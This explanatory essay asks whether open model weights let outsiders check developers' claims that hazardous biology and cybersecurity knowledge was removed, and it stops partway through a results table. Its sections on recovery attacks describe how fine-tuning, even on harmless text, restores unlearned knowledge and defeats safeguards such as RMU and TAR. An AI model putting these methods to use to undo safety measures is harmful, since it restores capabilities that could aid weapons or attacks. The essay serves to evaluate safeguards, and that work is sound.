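# Public model weights as a check on claims that hazardous knowledge was removed

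## What a removal claim says and who can check it

A removal claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks some hazardous knowledge or skill because of something the developer did in training. The knowledge would usually help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include virology papers and hacking guides unless someone intervenes. Developers have several ways to intervene, which differ considerably in what they leave in the finished model.

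Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, made such a claim about its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept the general coding material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

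Moonshot's claim covers only what it did to the data and what it measured afterwards. It did not claim that the model cannot hack, which would have been hard to defend because K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor on the same test. The two scores also don't measure how quickly a user who altered the model could recover the missing nine and a half points. Moonshot plans to publish the model's weights by November 4, which would let outsiders try to find out.

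### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that together represent what the model knows, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. No single weight corresponds to a fact, and any ability the model has in virology is spread across the weights. Nobody can check whether that ability remains by looking it up in the file, so they have to run the model.

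An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. "Open-source" usually means more than this, because the developer of an open-weight model may keep the training data and the source code private, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* points out. Outsiders can use a closed model only by exchanging text with the developer's service, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

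Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Training repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning repeats this process for far fewer steps, on data chosen by whoever runs it. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Someone else might use fine-tuning to restore knowledge that a developer removed, and a tester can use it to learn how hard that would be. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune through their service, but the developer decides what data to accept and can watch what happens.

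### Refusal training, data filtering, unlearning

Most developers begin with refusal training, which teaches the finished model to decline dangerous requests. This training leaves the knowledge in the weights and is easy to undo. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, said in October 2026 that her team had found removing such safeguards from open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost". A developer who has only done refusal training cannot justifiably claim to have removed the knowledge.

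Data filtering acts earlier: the developer removes hazardous material from the training data before training starts, so that the model does not learn it. Moonshot's measure is a form of data filtering. Mistakes in filtering are expensive because a developer who finds a gap after training must either retrain the model or patch it some other way.

Unlearning alters a model that has already learned the material, so that it no longer shows the knowledge. The best-known method for hazardous knowledge comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who call it RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU scrambles these lists when the text is hazardous and leaves them alone otherwise. It keeps a frozen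 copy of the original model, feeds the copy and the model under treatment two kinds of text, and adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\left\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\left\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-M_{\text{old}}(t)\right\|^2\right]$$

The sum on the left runs over the tokens $t$ of a hazardous document of length $L_f$. It is small when the new model's activations $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ are close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed direction that the researchers drew at random and $c$ scales it up. Later layers can make little use of such input. The sum on the right runs over harmless text of length $L_r$ and is small when the new activations match the frozen model's, $M_{\text{old}}(t)$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second goal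 relative to the first. Li and colleagues used biology papers and pages from the code-sharing site GitHub as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as harmless text. They changed the weights of only three layers.

Li and colleagues developed RMU with closed models in mind. They expected filtering to fail against an attacker who could restore the information by fine-tuning, and they recommended unlearning to companies that serve a model from their own machines, where an attacker sees only the model's answers and some of their probabilities. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a claim that knowledge was removed from one has to hold up against much stronger attacks than RMU was designed to resist.

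### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Testing a removal claim requires a measure of the knowledge that was supposedly removed. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organizations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000.

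The questions are a "proxy" because a public exam on how to make a weapon would itself teach people how to make one. Li and colleagues instead asked about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones, and they expected that a model that had lost the former would have lost much of the latter. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export rules. At the time, the alternative was the developers' own evaluations of hazardous ability, which were private. The public questions let outsiders use the same measure as the companies, and they remain in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method's biology and cybersecurity scores with RMU's.

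RMU did very well by that measure. The table gives the percent accuracy that Li and colleagues report for three open-weight models before and after treatment. MMLU, a general exam on 57 subjects, tests whether the treatment damaged the model's other abilities.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
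| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The general scores do not reflect a steep drop in accuracy on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones. The treatment had therefore removed introductory knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

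How much a WMDP score says about danger is a separate matter. Li and colleagues read it asymmetrically. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a weapon-maker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. The questions themselves are also uneven. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), raters went through a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, among them one asking which command changes a file's permissions. Suppose a model starts at 58%, then loses everything dangerous and nothing else. It should drop to chance on 108 questions and keep its old accuracy on the other 20:

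$$\frac{0.25\cdot 108+0.58\cdot 20}{128}\approx 0.30$$

If the model had answered all 20 harmless questions correctly, the figure would be nearer 0.37. A cybersecurity score that falls to 25% is therefore a slightly bad sign, because it suggests that the model lost ordinary computing knowledge too.

Another weakness is in the documents that come with the benchmark. WMDP includes collections of hazardous text for researchers to use in unlearning, on the assumption that a model that loses this text will fail the questions. *SHRED* (2026) ran a crude test of that assumption by searching the collections for the longer words in each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore have learned much of the material in WMDP's cybersecurity questions from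 other sources, so a developer who removed only what was in the supplied documents would have no good reason to expect the model to fail those questions.

A wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since a model may hold more than its answers reveal. Li and colleagues recognized this and trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to read the correct option off the treated model's activations at each layer. The probe did barely better than chance, but they allowed that RMU, which modified only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the publicly released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and found the knowledge mostly hidden and still recoverable. This test was possible because the treated model was available to download.

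### Three ways for an outsider to reach a model

Łucki and colleagues used public weights, so they needed nobody's permission and nobody could have stopped them from publishing. Government bodies can use public weights too. NIST, the US standards institute, has published results for Moonshot's earlier open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Results like these show what an unmodified model can do. Checking a removal claim usually takes more work, because the tester has to alter the model and measure again. Researchers do this with a recovery test, in which they fine-tune the supposedly clean model and measure how much of the missing knowledge returns.

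Developers can also give testers access, and for a closed model this is often the only way to get it. The developer chooses the testers and sets the terms. Li and colleagues suggested that a company might serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals, virologists and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws). A tester with both versions could compare them directly, which someone who has downloaded only the unlearned one cannot do. But the developer can also refuse access, and a developer with a doubtful claim has the most reason to refuse.

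Where a law provides for compelled access, a public authority can demand the model, its training data or the company's records without the developer's consent. Such a power takes resources to create and use, and companies resist it. If anyone who downloads the model can do the same checks, a legislator may reasonably ask why the state needs the power.

### The argument that public weights are enough

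On July 24, 2026, 25 firms published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face among its signers. CBS News later reported more than 70 companies, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives a total of more than 270 companies and organizations by August 3. Google and OpenAI are on that longer list, though both also sell closed models.

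The signatories argue that open weights provide transparency because a broad community of researchers can examine the models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They grant that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely, CBS News reports. Even if he is right about developing safeguards, public weights could help researchers test whether a safeguard works.

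From the letter's confidence in outside examination to the view that no law is needed, the steps would run like this:

1. A test on the weights can tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge.
2. Public weights give outsiders what they need to test the developer's claim.
3. Capable outsiders will run the test and publish in time to matter.
4. What they find also holds for closed models and for successor models, that is, later models from the same developer, built on or after the one they tested.

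Therefore no legal power to compel access is needed.

This argument is a reconstruction. The signatories' letter mentions neither removal claims nor powers of access, but it supports the second and third steps in a general way, since the signatories expect many people to examine open models and find things. The letter does not address whether a test can distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge, or whether results carry over to models that outsiders cannot download.

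Experiments can settle whether a test detects hidden knowledge, at least for the methods that people have tried. Whether capable outsiders will run the test soon enough depends on money, skill and motive. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which is too large for a graduate student to fine-tune on a desktop computer. The argument also depends heavily on findings about tested models applying to closed and later ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a champion of open weights, says the world needs frontier closed models as well, according to The Indian Express, so closed models are not about to disappear. If findings about open models do not transfer to closed ones, the claims of closed models' developers will go unchecked even if the rest of the argument is true.

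Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion applies only to checking removal claims. It does not cover other reasons an authority might want compelled access, such as investigating an accident.

A weaker version of the argument is that public weights only supplement legal access. When a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can check some removal claims without waiting for an authority to act, and the authority can concentrate on closed models. This requires only that the tests work in some cases and that somebody runs them occasionally. The results don't have to transfer to closed models, because legal access still covers those.

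## How fine-tuning tests tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

The simplest recovery test is hard to interpret because fine-tuning can itself teach a model. If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on virology papers and its virology score goes up, unlearning may have only hidden the knowledge, which would make the developer's claim false. But the model may instead have lost the knowledge and relearned it from the papers, as any model would. The argument that public weights are enough depends on a test that can distinguish these two cases.

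Earlier tests measured how quickly fine-tuning restored a model's score. If a few examples or training steps were enough, researchers inferred that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that such tests lack a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Some methods also slow fine-tuning on purpose, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Linear probes are not a good substitute, because they find little in models treated with RMU, yet people have obtained hazardous answers from those models with carefully worded prompts.

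### Fine-tune on some facts, test on others

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Now imagine another world in which the answer is 1949 instead of 1948, where a developer trains the same model on that world's books and websites and then applies the same unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact, the two sets of weights will not differ in any predictable way, and someone who examines one of them cannot tell which world it came from. In symbols,

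$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights after ordinary training, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they built a test that approximates it:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that give no clue to one another.
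2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Pick four fifths of the facts at random and fine-tune the unlearned model on these.
4. Measure accuracy on the remaining fifth, the held-out facts, which do not appear in the fine-tuning data.

A model cannot learn the year of an earthquake by training on the year of a treaty, because the two are unrelated. If fine-tuning on the treaty still raises its accuracy on the earthquake, the answer must already have been in the weights. The test works only if unlearning covered both the facts used for fine-tuning and the facts used for testing. A model that has only learned to withhold a body of knowledge has one general habit, and fine-tuning on some of the facts can break that habit for the rest.

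Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Deeb and Roger tested four sets of facts, each with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 held out. One set covers major events of the twentieth century and their years, and another comes from MMLU, sorted into broad subjects that have little in common. The hazardous-knowledge set is WMDP without the questions that overlapped with others or tested a skill. The last set pairs random names with random birthdays, which they had to teach the model before making it forget them.

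They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods. Gradient difference runs training backwards on the facts to forget, which makes the model worse at predicting them, while it trains normally on the material to keep. The other method trains the model on wrong answers. Each has a setting that controls how hard it pushes, and they chose one that reduced accuracy on the material to keep by no more than 5%. They summarize the outcome as a recovery rate:

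$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts, after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on held-out facts, after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the years, the MMLU subjects and WMDP. On the years, the researchers strengthened RMU until the model scored 25%, no better than guessing, even on material they wanted it to keep, but accuracy on the held-out years was still high after fine-tuning. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

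For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, though it was high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning leave relatively superficial changes in a model, which are easy to reverse. So when a study teaches a model invented facts and then removes them, the removal method may look much more thorough than it would on knowledge from the model's original training.

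To check whether the recovery test works when a model withholds only some facts on a topic, researchers built a model that hides selectively. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they trained only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays and give others. The withheld birthdays must still have been in the first half, which this second round of training left unchanged. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% on the others, and the recovery test quickly brought it back to 83%. This is one of the few experiments in which the researchers knew the knowledge was still there. They caution that a model might hide knowledge differently when no one has trained it to.

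### Reading a recovery score

The recovery rate is a plain ratio, which can mislead. Take some invented numbers. The questions have four options, so guessing yields 25%. The original model scores 65% on the held-out facts, before and after fine-tuning. The unlearned model scores 30%, and fine-tuning on other facts lifts it to 60%. The recovery rate is 60/65, or about 92%. But a model that knew nothing at all would get 25/65, or 38%, so the scale doesn't start at zero. Subtracting what guessing explains gives

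$$\frac{60-25}{65-25}=87.5\%$$

The 88% that Deeb and Roger report is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, it would mean a score of about 57% after fine-tuning, or roughly 80% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing. That lower figure still strongly supports their conclusion.

Both calculations assume that the model learned nothing about the held-out facts from the fine-tuning data. To check this, a tester needs a control model that was never trained on the facts and gets the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. The table continues the invented example with two possible outcomes for the control.

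| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 65% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 60% |
| Control, if the data taught nothing useful | 25% | 27% |
| Control, if the data taught the facts | 25% | 58% |

If the control ends at 27%, fine-tuning data can account for about two points above guessing, and the knowledge behind the other 33 points was in the unlearned model's weights. If the control reaches 58%, a model with no stored knowledge does nearly as well as the unlearned one. The test would then have come out the same way whether unlearning removed the facts or hid them, so the result neither supports nor refutes the developer's claim.

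As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on four fifths of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. But sampling error with this many questions can reach about 5.5 points, and taking the best result biases the figure upward. So learning some of the birthdays gave the model little or no help in guessing the others.

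A control for real facts is much harder to get, since every large language model was trained on text about the twentieth century. For the years and for WMDP, the test instead relies on the facts being independent of one another. A true control would be a model trained from scratch without the material, which costs about as much as training the original. Developers who filter their training data produce such models, which the next section covers.

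Retraining from scratch is practical for image classifiers, so an unlearned classifier can be compared with one that never saw the forgotten data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training images and then fine-tuned them only on the remaining images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data alone cannot explain the rise.

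Language models may behave differently, but this experiment has the control that most of the language-model studies lack, and its results agree with theirs. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that two measurements on the weights predicted how well a classifier would resist recovery. One is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the other is whether a model keeps working when its weights move in a straight line from one set to the other. Both measurements require the original model as well as the unlearned one.

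### Recovery with harmless text

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the hazardous subject avoids the control problem. Such data cannot teach the subject, so any recovery must come from knowledge the model already had.

Łucki and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether RMU, an unlearning method, had removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and the RMU version scored 29.9%. After they fine-tuned the RMU version on ten harmless examples that did not overlap with the hazardous knowledge, it scored 61.6%, and its general MMLU score fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on a thousand such examples restored all of the lost ability.

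They also trained separate versions of the same model with NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model to avoid hazardous answers, and with ordinary refusal training on the same topics. They scored whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so that a refusal would not be counted as missing knowledge. Fine-tuning on the ten harmless examples raised the NPO version's accuracy from 29.5% to 52.7% and the refusal-trained version's from 27.9% to 57.0%. The RMU version therefore recovered more accuracy than the refusal-trained one, even though nobody claims that refusal training removes knowledge. This result is hard to reconcile with a developer's claim that unlearning protects better than refusal training.

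In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU and also report that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the earlier performance. Some prompt changes alone, such as rephrasing the question, raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, used text closer to the subject. They fine-tuned an unlearned Zephyr-7B on general public information about the topics of some WMDP questions, after making sure that no passage directly answered one. They then removed the answer options from 70 questions, and GPT-4 graded the models' written answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.38, the unlearned model 1.67, and the fine-tuned model 5.2. More aggressive unlearning lowered the average to 1.16, and fine-tuning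 then raised it to 4.86.

These grades are weaker evidence than the held-out-facts test. The comparison included the original, unlearned and fine-tuned models but no control, so some of the improvement may have come from the articles even though they lacked the answers. Fluent answers can also be wrong. One looked far more informative than the unlearned model's but was based on a misreading of the question, and it got a 1 where the original model's answer got a 6. Hu and colleagues also used a simple unlearning method, so the result is limited evidence about better ones.

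Fine-tuning on harmless text does not always recover hidden knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies variants of the approach behind RMU and reports that a few examples of the forgotten material, or of related text, brought the knowledge back in full, while irrelevant text did not. Part of the disagreement with the 2024 results may come from what counts as unrelated, because the harmless text that Łucki and colleagues used belongs to a category that includes neighboring subjects such as general biology. The variants may also be more resistant to fine-tuning. A tester who had tried only irrelevant text on these models would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that attacks aimed at the biology knowledge could bring back cybersecurity knowledge, which those attacks could hardly have taught.

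At the other extreme, a tester can fine-tune on the forgotten text itself. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of that name, does this with invented facts about fictional authors. A language model graded eight methods on forgetting and on keeping everything else, and BLADE scored well ahead of the others. The paper reports that BLADE and a rival method both did worse after fine-tuning on the forgotten text. But that text contains the facts, so even a model that had truly lost them would learn them again. Without a control, the drop doesn't show whether the facts had been removed or only hidden.

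### Durable safeguards on a second attempt

By 2024 some developers of safeguards accepted that fine-tuning was the main threat to open-weight models and tried to build protections that would survive it. One of these, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), first unlearns hazardous knowledge in roughly the way RMU does, then trains the model further so that later fine-tuning won't undo the unlearning. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Another safeguard, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise.

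Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the safeguard developers' own attacks on the published models. For TAR, they used the original code and ran each of three attacks five times, with different random choices in training each time. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the model to about 45% on WMDP's biology questions. These figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score before TAR. For RepNoise, the researchers shuffled the order of the fine-tuning data, which the original evaluation had kept fixed. At some settings, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard.

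If an attack succeeds one time in five, a developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. Even after five runs, the chance that all of them failed is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. An attacker with the weights can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

Other small changes also overturned the results, including running the same attack with different training software. Fine-tuning on the harmless text that TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities restored much of the model's hazardous biology score. Qi and colleagues concluded, as other groups did that year, that a safeguard has not removed knowledge of a subject if training on data with no information about that subject brings the knowledge back. TAR seems to have worked largely by destabilizing fine-tuning, so some attacks failed because the training itself went wrong.

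They also criticize the developers for reporting an average over 28 attacks in their main table. Only 2 of the 28 used the method that both teams found effective, so it barely changed the average. Someone who wants the hazardous knowledge would use that method and ignore the other 26 attacks.

The WMDP score depended on how the questions were asked, even without fine-tuning. The first public version of TAR scored about 25%, no better than guessing, in the benchmark's standard format, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues then asked the same questions in an ordinary chat and let the model answer in its own words. Both GPT-4o and human readers identified which option it had chosen, and it scored above 45%.

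TAR's developers then released a second version that corrected a mistake in the training data, and the gap between the two formats disappeared. The corrected model was worse in other ways, often answering harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 55.0% on MMLU, against 65.7% for the model without TAR, and 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, against 74.4%. A model that can't do grade-school math may fail a biology test for reasons unrelated to biology, so its low score is weak evidence of what knowledge was removed.

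### Methods built to pass the test

Most of the unlearning methods in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since designed methods with recovery tests in mind. The results may therefore not apply to newer methods.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to explain why the older methods fail. One can picture a model's activations for one token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For text on the forgotten subject, the points spread widely along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along the rest, the minor components. They found that unlearning mostly moves the activations along the dominant components, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the minor components are much more likely to survive. Their simplified model of training predicts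 that the share of the change along direction $k$ that fine-tuning reverses is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the spread of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the spread, the exponent is 0.03 and fine-tuning reverses only 3%.

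They therefore tried to keep unlearning away from the dominant components by combining two techniques. One, from other researchers, removes those components from each update to the weights. The other, their own Minor Component Unlearning, removes them from the quantity that training reduces. They added both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of the model's fact-storing parts away from their original values. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, under the held-out-facts test that Deeb and Roger designed.

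| Model | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% (no unlearning) | not reported | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with both additions | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with both additions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

After fine-tuning, a model treated with RMU recovers about 91% of the original model's knowledge, corrected for guessing. With the best combination, it recovers about 20%, and its MMLU score hardly drops. This is real progress over 2024 methods. For MLP Breaking, though, most of the gain comes from the other researchers' addition, which alone reduced the score after fine-tuning from 55.8% to 37.2%. Minor Component Unlearning alone reduced it only to 52.0%.

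The 31.6% is harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues' theory is about how hard a change is to reverse, so it predicts a low score whether the knowledge is gone from the weights or is still there but hard for fine-tuning to recover. The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights. They do argue that even unlimited fine-tuning could not reliably rebuild the minor components. But TAR also looked durable in its developers' own tests, and outsiders have not yet tried to break this method. I expect at least some of the gap to close when they do.

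Another approach is to compare the weights before and after unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, did this for 12 methods on four models of up to 32 billion weights. They estimated how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight, separately for hazardous text, harmless text from the same field and general text, and then measured how far unlearning shifted these sensitivities. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the 12 methods shifted the sensitivities for hazardous text by less than 0.1%, so they probably removed little. RMU shifted them by about 7%, but it shifted those for harmless text from the same field by about 6%, which fits the earlier finding that it damages introductory knowledge too.

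Ataee and Triantafillou write that a large shift shows that the model changed but doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The same method could also behave quite differently on another model or benchmark, so a result for one unlearned model may not apply to the next. Ataee and Triantafillou also cite 2026 work by Bakman and colleagues in which a single step of fine-tuning was still enough to bring forgotten knowledge back.

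### Why recovery refutes a claim and failure does not confirm it

Deeb and Roger define the ideal unlearning method as the one that leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest accuracy on the held-out facts. A tester can only measure the attacks that they try, and the best attack does at least as well as any of those:

$$\max_{A}\ \text{Acc}(A)\ \ge\ \text{Acc}(A_{\text{tried}})$$

Here $A$ ranges over all attacks and $\text{Acc}$ is accuracy on the held-out facts. Every test result is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy an attacker could reach. If the result is 60% and a control stays at 27%, the knowledge was in the weights and the removal claim is false, regardless of other test results. If the result is 27%, another attack might still reach 60%.

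A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a failed recovery should count for. Suppose that, given the record of earlier methods, a tester thinks it 80% likely that an unlearned model still holds the knowledge, and that the test would find it nine times in ten. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the knowledge is still there falls to

$$\frac{0.8\cdot 0.1}{0.8\cdot 0.1+0.2}\approx 29\%$$

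If the test would find hidden knowledge only half the time, the same failure leaves the probability at 67%. So a failed recovery is evidence of removal, but its strength depends on how good the test is at finding this kind of hidden knowledge. For methods designed to resist fine-tuning, nobody knows how often the test would find it. The selective-hiding experiment gives some reassurance, but it covered only one kind of hiding. Deeb and Roger describe a case that their test would probably miss, in which unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model, so that uncovering some facts does not uncover the others.

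General damage from unlearning can also keep a model's score low after fine-tuning, even if the hazardous knowledge is still there. When Xiao and colleagues applied RMU to the biology questions, the score after fine-tuning was 49.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original model. But RMU had also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from missing biology knowledge and how much from general damage. Fine-tuning the original model in the same way helps show how the training itself affects the score, but it cannot correct for damage from unlearning.

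For unlearned models, the first step of the argument for public weights is therefore half right. Tests on the weights can show that a developer hid knowledge they claimed to have removed, and have done so for most of the methods that people have examined closely. But a test that fails to recover the knowledge doesn't verify that it is gone.

A test can support a developer's claim if the claim states how much effort the safeguard withstands. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools, but not that it would withstand a longer attack. Developers could similarly state how much data, computing and expertise it takes to recover the hazardous knowledge. Such claims would be less impressive than claims of removal, but much easier to check. However, attackers have unlimited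 time and copies when a model's weights are open, so a rating would have to cover a very large amount of effort to offer much reassurance.

The held-out-facts test is also limited to facts, while many hazardous abilities are skills. The test needs items that don't help with one another, and Deeb and Roger name coding as an ability for which such items would be hard to assemble, because practice at one programming task makes a model better at others. Cybersecurity has the same problem, since the worry there is usually that a model can find and exploit a flaw it has never seen. If fine-tuning improves a model's hacking score, the tester cannot rule out that the fine-tuning taught the model to hack. Only a control model can settle this, and few outsiders will have one.

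## Whether filtered training data survives the same tests

If a model never saw hazardous material, fine-tuning can only teach it the subject, because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover. A successful recovery therefore refutes a claim of unlearning but not a claim of data filtering. On a filtered model, the test measures how much effort it takes to add the knowledge.

That effort is the recovery cost: the data, computing and expertise needed to bring the missing ability back to a stated level. For a target score $s$ it is

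$$C(s)=\min_{A:\ \text{score}(A)\,\ge\, s}\Big[\text{data}(A)+\text{computing}(A)+\text{expertise}(A)\Big]$$

where $A$ ranges over every way of altering the model that reaches the target. Nobody can try them all, so each successful attack only gives an upper bound. If one attack reaches the target for $80, the recovery cost is at most $80.

The usual target is the score of a model trained the same way without the filter. Several groups that study filtering have trained both models, which gives them a control that most unlearning studies lack.

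### A language model that never read the papers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test on language models. Researchers from EleutherAI, which builds open language models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford tested whether leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training data would keep that knowledge out of the model.

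Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for technical terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from the biology papers that WMDP's creators collected as hazardous. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Nearly all of the classifier's labeled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help it recognize the same content in other kinds of text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

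The team tried several filter strengths. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist caught, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage on more specialized text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage only, which lowered the share removed there to 5.0%. The team then trained 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters.

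Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. The study therefore also used two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions whose answers three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Guessing scores 25% on both.

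| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
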